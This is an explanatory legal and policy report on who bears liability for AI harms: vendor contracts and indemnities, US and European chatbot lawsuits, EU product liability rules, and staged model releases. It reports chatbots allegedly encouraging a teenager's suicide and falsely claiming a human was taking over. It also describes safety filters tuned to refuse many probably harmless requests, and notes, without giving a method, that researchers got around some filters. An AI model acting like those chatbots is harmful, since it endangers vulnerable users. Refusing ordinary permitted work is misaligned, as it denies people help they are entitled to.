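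The firm could refuse to promise the clinics more than the developer promises the firm, but a competitor might accept the clinics' terms. The firm could also charge for the risk. If the chance of a million-dollar injury claim is 1 in 1,000 each year, the promise costs the firm 1,000 dollars a year on average, or 50 dollars for each of its 20 clinics, which is a small addition to the price. But those fees wouldn't cover the claim in the year of the injury, so the firm would also need an insurer or large reserves.

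The two contracts may also last for different periods. Anthropic can change its standard terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively, while the firm may have promised its clinics copyright cover for three years. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement is better for customers because OpenAI can't materially reduce its indemnity for outputs without their written consent. Microsoft keeps its terms fixed for the length of a subscription, but customers must generally adopt any safeguards it adds to the list within six months.

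A copyright claim can hurt the firm even if the developer pays. If OpenAI expects a claim against one of its services, it can buy the necessary rights or replace the service. If neither is feasible, it can end the contract and refund what the customer has prepaid for unused services. Anthropic can suspend a customer's access if the law prohibits the service or would make it much more expensive to provide, and accepts no liability for the customer's losses. If the firm lost access either way, it would still owe its clinics a working assistant, so it would have to find another model quickly or break its own contracts.

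### Why developers cover copyright but not injuries

Copyright indemnities for AI grew out of an older practice in the software industry. Microsoft said in 2023 that it already defended customers against claims that its products infringed intellectual property rights, and that its new commitment extended this to the output of its Copilot assistants. *Microsoft Announces New Generative AI Copyright Commitment* (Lucariello, 2023) presents the move as a response to customers' concerns.

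Microsoft's first indemnity covered paid commercial Copilots but not free, consumer or custom-built ones. By December 2023, customers who built their own products on Azure OpenAI were also eligible if they adopted the required safeguards. In October 2023, Google Cloud offered to cover claims about both its training data and its models' outputs, without requiring customers to renegotiate. OpenAI's *Business terms* also covered claims about training data.

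This history supports sales pressure as an explanation. Nearly any business might publish text or code from a model, so fear of copyright claims could slow sales to all of them. Far fewer customers were building something that could injure a patient. Software companies also had standard wording for intellectual property claims that they could extend, but they did not usually cover injuries caused by what customers built.

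Lawsuits against developers help explain why they could afford to indemnify customers. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued in 2024 over books that Anthropic had copied, many of them from pirate sites. A judge ruled in 2025 that training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. The case began after the first indemnities, so it can't have prompted them, but it shows whom rights holders prefer to sue. The authors sued the company that chose the books and had the money, rather than its thousands of customers. If rights holders would sue the developer anyway, promising to protect customers adds little to the developer's expected loss. This reasoning is weaker for claims over outputs, which the settlement didn't cover, because a publisher might well sue the business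 that printed a copied passage.

Developers also have a good argument based on control. They choose the training data, which customers can't inspect. The exclusions mostly fit this argument, since the customer bears the claim if it supplied the text, edited the output or switched off the filter. But customers can't inspect what the model learned about drug doses either, although a clinic can control whether anyone checks a dose before a patient receives it. Control is therefore a reason for developers to share the cost of injuries with their customers, but not an obvious reason for developers to bear none of it.

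Injuries may also be harder to insure than copyright claims. US copyright law limits statutory damages, which courts can award without proof of actual loss, to 150,000 dollars per work even for wilful infringement. The cost of an injury has no comparable limit and depends heavily on what the customer built. If a developer charged clinics the same price for injury cover as marketing agencies, it would probably attract too many clinics. Still, the *Bartz* settlement shows that modest sums per work can add up to a very large bill, and developers could charge medical customers more. OpenAI already has separate terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare, in which it extends the copyright indemnity to medical customers but tells them to verify the information and not to rely "primarily or solely" on the output when making decisions about patients.

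Sales pressure is the best supported of these explanations because it appears in an account from the time. Insurability is plausible, but the contracts contain no evidence that developers asked insurers to cover injuries or that insurers refused.

### What larger customers can negotiate

The best-known figures on AI vendors' contracts come from Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, published by Stanford Law School. She used data from TermScout, a company that rates how favourable technology contracts are to each side. In her sample, 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability, compared with 81 percent of software-as-a-service (SaaS) vendors, which rent software to customers online. Only 38 percent of AI vendors capped the customer's liability, so at least half of the AI contracts capped the vendor's liability but not the customer's. Anthropic's and OpenAI's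 standard terms cap both, which makes them more balanced than many.

Only 33 percent of the AI vendors offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims. All four large companies discussed here do, so those that don't are probably smaller vendors, many of which build on a large developer's model. A clinic that buys from one of them may have no copyright cover, even though the vendor has cover from the developer. Mack also found that 17 percent of AI contracts promised that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42 percent of SaaS contracts.

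She writes that AI vendors often set caps below industry norms, but her percentages show only how many contracts have a cap, not how high the caps are. She thanks TermScout for access to data from thousands of technology contracts but doesn't say how many came from AI vendors. The figures also describe the terms vendors offered, which may differ from those their largest customers signed.

In the same data, only 17 percent of AI vendors explicitly committed to complying with all applicable laws, compared with 36 percent of SaaS vendors. Law Journal Newsletters (2025) therefore suggested that customers seek a commitment that also covers future rules, and the right to audit the vendor. Anthropic's standard terms already commit both parties to complying with the laws that apply to them.

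The US government's version of the OpenAI agreement, approved in April 2026, shows how much a large customer's terms can differ from the standard ones. OpenAI deleted the customer's indemnity and the arbitration clause, and it can't make material changes unless both parties sign. The cap no longer applies to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. If OpenAI had developed the clinic assistant and a federal agency had bought it, the agency could seek the full $2 million instead of $60,000, but it would have to prove negligence.

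In place of the indemnity, the government promises that its applications won't give rise to claims against OpenAI. If they do, OpenAI could claim only for breach of that promise, and the ordinary liability cap would normally apply. For an agency that paid $60,000 a year, liability would then be capped at $60,000 instead of unlimited.

The agreement shows that OpenAI is willing to sell on these terms when it has to. According to the addendum, the changes were made because procurement laws conflict with the standard contract, so the agreement doesn't prove that other large buyers could get the same terms by bargaining. Still, a hospital chain could reasonably ask why a federal clinic gets uncapped recovery for injuries caused by negligence when its own clinics don't.

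Some private customers may already have such terms. In the government agreement, the order form sets out what a particular customer is buying and overrides the rest of the contract. A negotiated exception could therefore appear in a document that only the two parties see. Public terms also don't show how often developers have paid under their indemnities. Developers probably pay most of this money through confidential settlements.

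## What can injured people recover despite the contracts?

The patient in the clinic case didn't agree to any of the contracts, so the 60,000-dollar cap doesn't apply to her. She can sue the developer, the software firm and the clinic for the full 2 million dollars. But nobody promised her anything, so she has to prove her case under the general law of injuries.

The terms can still hurt an injured person's case indirectly. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued in Georgia because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. OpenAI won in May 2025 without a trial, partly because the court found that a reasonable reader who had seen its warnings about errors would not have taken the statement as fact. It also helped OpenAI that the journalist hadn't believed the claim and that Walters had lost no money. The warnings were addressed to users, but they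 weakened Walters's claim because it depended on how a user would read the output.

### What an outsider has to prove

To win in negligence, the patient must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than it should have, that this caused her injury, and that the law compensates her kind of loss. She must show that each is more likely than not. According to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026), a law firm's summary of the taskforce's views, English courts will probably ask whether the developer tested the system adequately, installed enough safeguards, watched for problems and could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

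When a user harms somebody else, the parties often dispute whether the AI developer had a duty to the victim. Several people have sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. One *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT "actively assisted and encouraged" the attack. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has asked a federal court to dismiss three of these suits. On a motion to dismiss, the court decides whether the allegations would amount to a valid claim if they were true, so a ruling for the victims would not establish that OpenAI did anything wrong.

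Under strict product liability, the patient would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but not that the maker was careless. A product can be defective because of its design or because the maker failed to warn about a danger. But many American courts judge a design by asking whether the maker could have used a safer one at reasonable cost, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful.

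A design claim against a chatbot can be specific. The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing him over to a human when no human was there. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) lists this claim alongside the parents' allegation that the chatbot praised his preparations. If the allegation about the message is true, OpenAI could have removed the message without restricting what ChatGPT can discuss.

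These claims work only if the chatbot counts as a product. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would leave the families with negligence and other claims that are harder to prove. ChatGPT probably wouldn't count as a product under English law either. According to Clyde & Co, the UK's product liability statute may cover an AI-enabled smart fridge but is unlikely to cover standalone software. If the clinic assistant gave the same wrong dose through an infusion pump and through a website, the patient on the pump might be the only one able to sue without proving carelessness.

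### Two findings against companies

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay for its chatbot's mistake. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. A linked page on the airline's website said the discount was not available after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights, and the airline refused his refund request.

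The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false information, without reasonable care, to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It calculated that Moffatt should have paid $979.48 and awarded him the $650.88 he had overpaid, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

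Air Canada also relied on its conditions of carriage but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so that defence failed for lack of evidence. The tribunal didn't decide whether a properly drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, writes that the airline called its chatbot "a separate legal entity", but those words are the tribunal's description of what the argument amounted to, since Air Canada never explained why it wasn't responsible.

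Moffatt's loss was purely financial, and courts usually allow negligence claims for such losses only when the parties have a close relationship. He had one with Air Canada because he was its customer. The company that built the chatbot took no part in the case. If it was an outside supplier, its contract with Air Canada would determine whether it had to contribute to the $812.02.

German publishers who had no contract with Google won a case against it in Munich after its AI Overviews, the summaries it puts above search results, falsely linked them to subscription scams. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German courts had treated search engines as indirectly responsible for other people's content, and so liable only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. In a decision dated 28 May 2026, a regional court held Google directly liable for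 the summaries. Google's system had combined its sources into new statements that appeared in none of them.

The court also rejected the argument that users should check the answer themselves, because the summary read as complete and carried no visible warning. In *Walters*, by contrast, OpenAI's warnings counted in its favour. A developer could respond to both decisions by putting clearer warnings beside its answers, although it might still be liable in Germany.

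The publishers won an interim injunction ordering Google not to repeat the claims. Each violation can bring a fine of up to 250,000 euros, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. They did not win damages. German claimants can get an injunction without proving fault, but they generally have to prove it to recover money. Google said it would appeal. Vetrugno lists related rulings in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose ruling would carry more weight than these decisions.

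### American suits over chatbots

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of whether an AI app counts as a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including those for product liability. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed.

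The defendants had also argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The judge was not ready to accept this, and wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate" why words assembled by a language model are speech, as Futurism reports. This early procedural ruling allowed Garcia to try to prove a defect, and the defendants could have raised the speech argument again later.

Garcia's case never went before a jury. In January 2026, Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle lawsuits over injuries to underage users, including two suicides, according to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Press reports included Garcia's suit among them. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that helped bring the suit, still listed it as active in February, perhaps because the parties had not completed the settlement. Settlements can compensate these families, but they create no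 precedent, so the next family has to argue the product and speech questions again.

Dozens of families and former users are now suing OpenAI in San Francisco. California coordinated twelve suits against the company in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and the group had grown to 33 by 1 December. Coordination lets one judge handle shared questions but doesn't indicate who will win. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a suit brought by the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The father alleges that ChatGPT drew his son into dark philosophical conversations and later helped him schedule posts to appear after his death. The two sides were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

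Another pair of suits concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the suit over his death while a related case continued in state court. OpenAI could try to use its terms against the son's estate because he was an end user, but his mother was a third party who had accepted no terms for his account. In her case, OpenAI can argue instead that her son's crime broke the chain of causation.

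A third party can sometimes get protection before any injury. In April 2026, a woman who said her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to harass her won a temporary order requiring OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a further hearing in May. The judge issued it as an emergency ruling and didn't decide whether OpenAI owed her money (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

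The closest thing to a jury test was a social media case in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman over the design of their platforms. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that $3 million was to compensate her and $3 million was to punish the companies, $2.1 million of it from Meta. The jury found that the companies had breached their duty by failing to warn about the risks. A chatbot user might therefore be able to win a failure-to-warn claim without a court deciding whether software is a product, but each case would still depend on its own evidence of causation.

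### When a user can escape the terms

A user who accepted the terms is in a worse position than a stranger, but courts refuse to enforce some terms. In the United States, the outcome again depends partly on whether a chatbot is a product. Under the American Law Institute's summary of product liability law, which many courts follow, disclaimers and waivers don't defeat a claim for injury caused by a defective new product. If ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI's $240 liability cap would probably not apply to a subscriber physically injured by a defect. If it is a service, she would have to persuade a court not to enforce the cap.

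One way to recover despite a contract is to argue unconscionability, a doctrine that lets courts refuse to enforce very unfair terms. California courts look at both how the parties made the contract and how one-sided it is, and the more they find of one, the less they need of the other. They usually consider a take-it-or-leave-it standard form somewhat unfair in how it was made, so most disputes are about its content. A low liability cap on a free service is fairly easy to defend. The unlimited indemnity that Anthropic asks of someone who pays $20 a month looks more vulnerable, especially as Anthropic caps its own liability to that user at six months' fees, or $120.

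California also bars companies from using a contract to escape liability for fraud, wilful injury or violations of law. Its supreme court held in 2025 that this rule applies to caps on damages as well as to complete exclusions. The rule is much less helpful to a user with an ordinary negligence claim, and an arbitration clause may keep her out of court altogether. In 2011, the US Supreme Court stopped states from striking down class-action waivers in arbitration clauses merely because consumers had small claims and no power to bargain.

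European consumers have stronger protection. Under EU law, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense, contrary to good faith. The rest of the contract normally still applies. In the UK, a business also can't exclude or limit its liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence. It could disclaim liability for a lost flight refund only if the term passed a fairness test, and it couldn't disclaim liability for an injury if its negligence led to a wrong insulin dose.

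Minors have another route because California, like most states, lets them cancel most contracts before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If a minor dies, California gives the heirs the same right. Courts have disagreed about whether a minor who keeps using an online service can cancel only the terms he dislikes.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises most of these issues. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at age 16. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) recounts his parents' allegations that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and offered to help draft a suicide note. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

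In its answer that November, OpenAI cited its terms of use. The terms barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, prohibited its use for self-harm and told users not to treat its output as their only source of truth. OpenAI argued that Adam's misuse had caused or contributed to his death, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The contract argument has an obvious weakness because Adam, the user, was a minor, and his parents can try to cancel the contract on his behalf. They also have two kinds of claim. The survival action is Adam's own claim, which passed to them, so defences against him apply to it. The wrongful death claim is for the parents' own loss, and they accepted no terms covering Adam's account. That claim could still fail, because California courts have let a valid waiver by the person who died defeat the family's negligence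 claim.

The terms may be more useful to OpenAI as evidence. A jury could reduce the damages if it decides that Adam knowingly got around the safeguards. But a maker is normally responsible for misuse it could foresee, and the terms' ban on self-harm suggests that OpenAI foresaw it. A 2026 summary of *Raine v. OpenAI* describes the suit as ongoing, so no jury has accepted or rejected the defence OpenAI pleaded based on its terms.

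### The new European product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 defines software and AI systems as products, whether a customer downloads them or uses them over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Each member state must adopt national laws to implement the directive, which applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

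An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a system may change by learning after its release. The maker also remains responsible for defects caused by updates it controls, so a developer can't defend itself by showing that the model was safe at launch.

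Proof is still difficult, because the company usually holds the evidence. The directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once the claimant has shown that her claim is plausible. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

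If the case is so technically complex that the claimant would still face excessive difficulty proving her case, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as she shows that they are likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Under these rules, the patient in the clinic case could get the test records for the model's dose calculations, and perhaps would not have to explain which of its parameters produced the error.

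The presumption based on broken safety rules will be weaker at first than the EU planned, because it has postponed many of the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, its main law on AI safety. Clyde & Co gives the new dates as December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for some AI built into regulated products. A claimant can't rely on a breach of a requirement that doesn't yet apply, though older safety laws, such as those on medical devices, still apply.

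If several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. Suppose the clinic assistant injures a patient in Lyon, her loss is 2 million euros, and the software firm can pay only 300,000. If the model itself was a defective component, she can recover the full amount from the developer. If the defect was only in the firm's own code, the developer owes her nothing, and she is left 1.7 million euros short.

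No contract can exclude or limit this liability to the injured person. Companies can still divide the loss among themselves, so the developer could try to recover from the software firm under an indemnity. In the Lyon case, it would get at most the firm's 300,000 euros and bear the other 1.7 million. The directive therefore leaves business contracts largely intact, but moves the risk that a business customer goes bankrupt from the patient to the developer.

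It also leaves some large gaps. A maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. The defence could matter a good deal for models whose behaviour surprises even their developers.

Information isn't a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. A developer might argue that a wrong dose from a chatbot is also just bad information. The patient would reply that the chatbot's software produced the error, while the newspaper only printed one. The patient's reading of the directive seems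 better, since it was written to include AI.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to prove, including claims for losses that the product rules do not cover, such as those from discrimination. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claimants with those losses still depend on each member state's own law.

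### Bills and state suits in the United States

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 would move liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would treat AI systems as products, let injured people sue under federal law and restrict contract terms that limit this liability. It would give the clinic's patient a new claim against the developer. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June, would protect developers who publish certain information about a model from many claims when a doctor or other professional uses it. The patient might then lose her existing claim against the developer.

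More recently, senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that others misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Some bills would instead shield developers from liability for very large harms. In October 2026, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that Washington was still fighting over whether Congress would act, and suggested that the courts might become the industry's most powerful regulator.

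Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, foreseeability and the rest of the claim. Another California law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation of that law can sue for the greater of their losses or $1,000 per violation.

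State governments are also suing under existing laws. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, after Florida filed a similar one in June. The main allegation is that OpenAI described its products as safe when they were harmful. Texas has since sued too. An attorney general can sue without having accepted OpenAI's terms, so the arbitration clause and class-action waiver don't block these suits. But penalties normally go to the state, and injured people benefit only if the court also orders repayment or the company changes its product.

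### The case against wide liability

Developers' best argument about speech comes from a case about a book. In 1991, a US appeals court refused to hold the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* strictly liable to readers who had relied on it to choose mushrooms, fallen severely ill and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that such liability could discourage people from publishing. OpenAI similarly argues in the Florida shooting cases that ChatGPT isn't a product and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

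This argument is strong for a chatbot that explains how a rifle works, since a library does the same. It is weaker for a chatbot that falsely says a human is taking over, or for one designed to keep a distressed teenager talking. The *Garcia* judge's distinction between an app's design and its ideas seems sensible, but it will be hard to apply when plaintiffs claim that the design produced the ideas. According to Security Management, Google had a weaker defense in Munich because the court held that AI-generated statements have no free-speech protection of their own.

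Wide liability could also lead developers to withdraw products that do more good than harm. Suppose a free chatbot gives a million people advice about medicines. In a year, it prevents 500 injuries and causes 50, and each injury costs $10,000. The chatbot therefore saves users $5 million and costs them $500,000. A developer that had to pay for all 50 injuries would owe that $500,000 and receive nothing for the 500 it prevented, so it might block every question about medicines.

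The developer could avoid that outcome by charging each user 50 cents to cover the cost. Under negligence, it also wouldn't have to pay for injuries that reasonable care couldn't prevent. Charging would be harder if many users would leave over any fee, or if lawyers and disputed claims made the true cost several times higher.

The number of potential claims also worries defendants. Schneier, who supports liability for companies that deploy AI, estimates that Google could produce 16,000 wrong summaries every second, based on a 10 percent error rate and 5 trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the real figure must be lower. He accepts that most errors are harmless, but thinks it would be good if Google were forced to make serious ones very rare. A company that hired human writers would be responsible for what they wrote, and if using AI removed that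 responsibility, companies would have a reason to replace careful people with error-prone software.

VandeHei and Allen point out that plaintiffs can use a developer's public warnings as proof that it foresaw the danger, so its lawyers may advise it to say less. The developer can answer that its warnings show it took the danger seriously, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer silence. If the developer did stay silent, liability would make it harder for customers to learn about the risks they were accepting, and court-ordered disclosure would help only after somebody had been hurt.

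### Losses that stay where they fall

Even a generous reading of these rules leaves many losses uncompensated. The table shows who could claim from a developer for some common losses, assuming the claimant can prove the facts.

| Loss | US negligence law | EU product liability directive |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose injures a patient | Covered, if the developer was careless | Covered, if the software was defective |
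| An agent deletes a user's family photographs | Limited by the terms, if they hold | Covered, if the software was defective |
| An agent buys a 3,000-dollar ticket by mistake | Limited by the terms, if they hold | Not covered |
| A supplier's faulty update costs a software firm its customers | Usually not covered | Not covered |

The European directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data, but excludes property and data that people use only for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, and companies can't claim under it. American negligence law also generally doesn't compensate people for purely financial losses if they had no close relationship with the defendant, because one mistake could otherwise lead to claims from an almost unlimited number of people. In the example Hopkins and colleagues imagine, the maker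 of a sepsis tool loses its hospital contracts because of another firm's update. It would probably recover nothing from that firm.

Some people have a valid claim in theory but can't show that the AI caused their injury. Suppose doctors normally miss a certain illness in 400 out of 10,000 patients, and a faulty model raises this to 600, causing 200 more missed diagnoses. For any one of the 600 patients, the chance that the fault was responsible is only one in three, so none of them can show that it more likely than not caused their missed diagnosis. All 600 could lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the 200 injuries. Some courts have made exceptions in such cases, mainly for patients who lost a chance of recovery. The presumptions in the European directive might not help, since the claimant must still show that the fault likely caused the injury.

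These patients would also have to know that a model was involved. Moffatt won partly because he had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A patient rarely sees the output an AI assistant gave her doctor, and a job applicant may never learn that software ranked her low.

When many people each suffer a small loss, their claims may be easy to prove but too small to pursue individually, and a class-action waiver stops users from bringing them together. Unless an attorney general takes up the case, the users bear the losses, even if each of them would have won.

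## Who carries the risk during a staged release?

A developer that stages a release chooses who is exposed to a model's faults first. OpenAI made the practice widely known in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text-writing model. It published a small version in February, held back the largest for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, and published that one in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone could download each version once it was published, so the stages differed only in the size of the model. Developers now mostly stage releases by audience, giving a small group the full model before everyone else.

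### The five stages

A full staged release starts with internal use, then moves through outside testing, selected partners and a paid preview to general access. Developers often merge or skip stages, and they differ in who has to approve each stage.

During internal use, the developer's staff try the model on their own work. A fault can damage the company's systems and, if the model has internet access, affect people outside the company. Usually only employees can detect the fault and only the company can stop it, because hardly anyone else knows the model exists.

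In outside testing, specialist firms or government institutes look for faults that the developer's staff missed. They can end their own tests, but they usually can't stop the release. A June 2026 White House order created a voluntary framework for developers to share models with the US government up to 30 days before public release, according to CyberScoop.

Selected partners then use the model on real systems. If it makes a mistake, such as breaking a payment system while repairing it, the partners and their customers suffer. Everyone else is at risk if a thief gets into a partner's account. Partners can report faults and stop using the model, and the developer can withdraw it from all of them.

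Customers in a paid preview may start building the model into products, which exposes end users to risk from a preview they have never heard of. The customers may also have less protection than they would after the full release, since OpenAI excludes beta services from its indemnities.

With general access, anyone can run into a fault or exploit it, and far more people can detect it. A user can close her account, but only the developer or a government can stop everyone from using the system. A third party can complain or sue.

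A small first stage reveals common faults much more reliably than rare ones. If a fault affects each user independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* users encounters it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Among 200 users, that chance is 87 percent for a fault that affects one user in 100, but only 2 percent for a fault that affects one in 10,000. If the developer then releases the model to a million people, the rarer fault will affect about 100 of them. The first users also need to resemble the later ones, because security engineers at a bank, for example, are unlikely to discover how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager.

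### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic feared that attackers would soon have similar tools, so it kept the model from the public and gave defenders a head start.

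It chose eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All eleven launch partners were headquartered in the United States. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the public heard of it.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It justified the expansion in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) by saying that each newcomer had to meet security requirements and estimating that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150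 more organizations* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new participants, so a small country's government couldn't easily find out whether the companies that supplied its power grid were among them.

Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need such tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the 200 or so organisations with access in June were one in a thousand. The rest still benefited when those with access fixed software they all used. A small bank outside the programme was safer when Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows, but it couldn't use the model to check the programs its own staff wrote.

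On 9 June, after a nine-week wait, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters that block most work on finding or exploiting flaws. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

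Three days later, the US government showed that it could stop a release too. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's filters, and the government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off all users because it couldn't check nationality quickly enough. Fable came back on 1 July. By then, a set of American organisations had regained Mythos with government approval, given on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating over its other partners, including the foreign ones. Business customers who had built on Fable lost it for almost three weeks, and under its commercial terms Anthropic accepts no liability for losses when the law forces a suspension.

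Anthropic then widened access without letting most people use the model directly. From 21 August, companies on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when someone can give the model instructions directly, and much less likely when a customer receives only a finished patch or alert. Providing only these outputs seems a sensible way to help organisations that would never qualify as partners.

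### Fable, Mythos and the verification tiers

Since October 2026, security workers have been able to apply for Mythos directly. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Tier | Intended work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Checking flaws, analysing malware, responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
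| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews every application for that tier together with the US government, so when a European firm that tests power grids applies, a foreign government helps review its application. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

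Individual security researchers thus had to wait about six months after the April announcement to apply for a Mythos model. They could already get reduced safeguards on weaker Claude models, sometimes quickly. An AppSec Santa newsletter (2026) describes a researcher whose work Claude blocked in the morning and whose application Anthropic approved that afternoon.

In November, Anthropic upgraded both versions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they remain the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to all users, while organisations working on cyber defence or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

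The split leaves ordinary users worse off in some ways in order to protect outsiders. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and its June repair blocked even more. A programmer fixing her own website may get a refusal because the answer could also help an attacker. Anthropic also began keeping all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, CyberScoop reports. The company says it doesn't train new models on this data, but customers' confidential material stays on its servers for longer.

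Customers also depend on safeguards they don't operate, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) points out to companies assessing their suppliers. Customers can't tell from a few refusals whether the filters would stop a determined attacker, and they have no say when Anthropic adjusts them.

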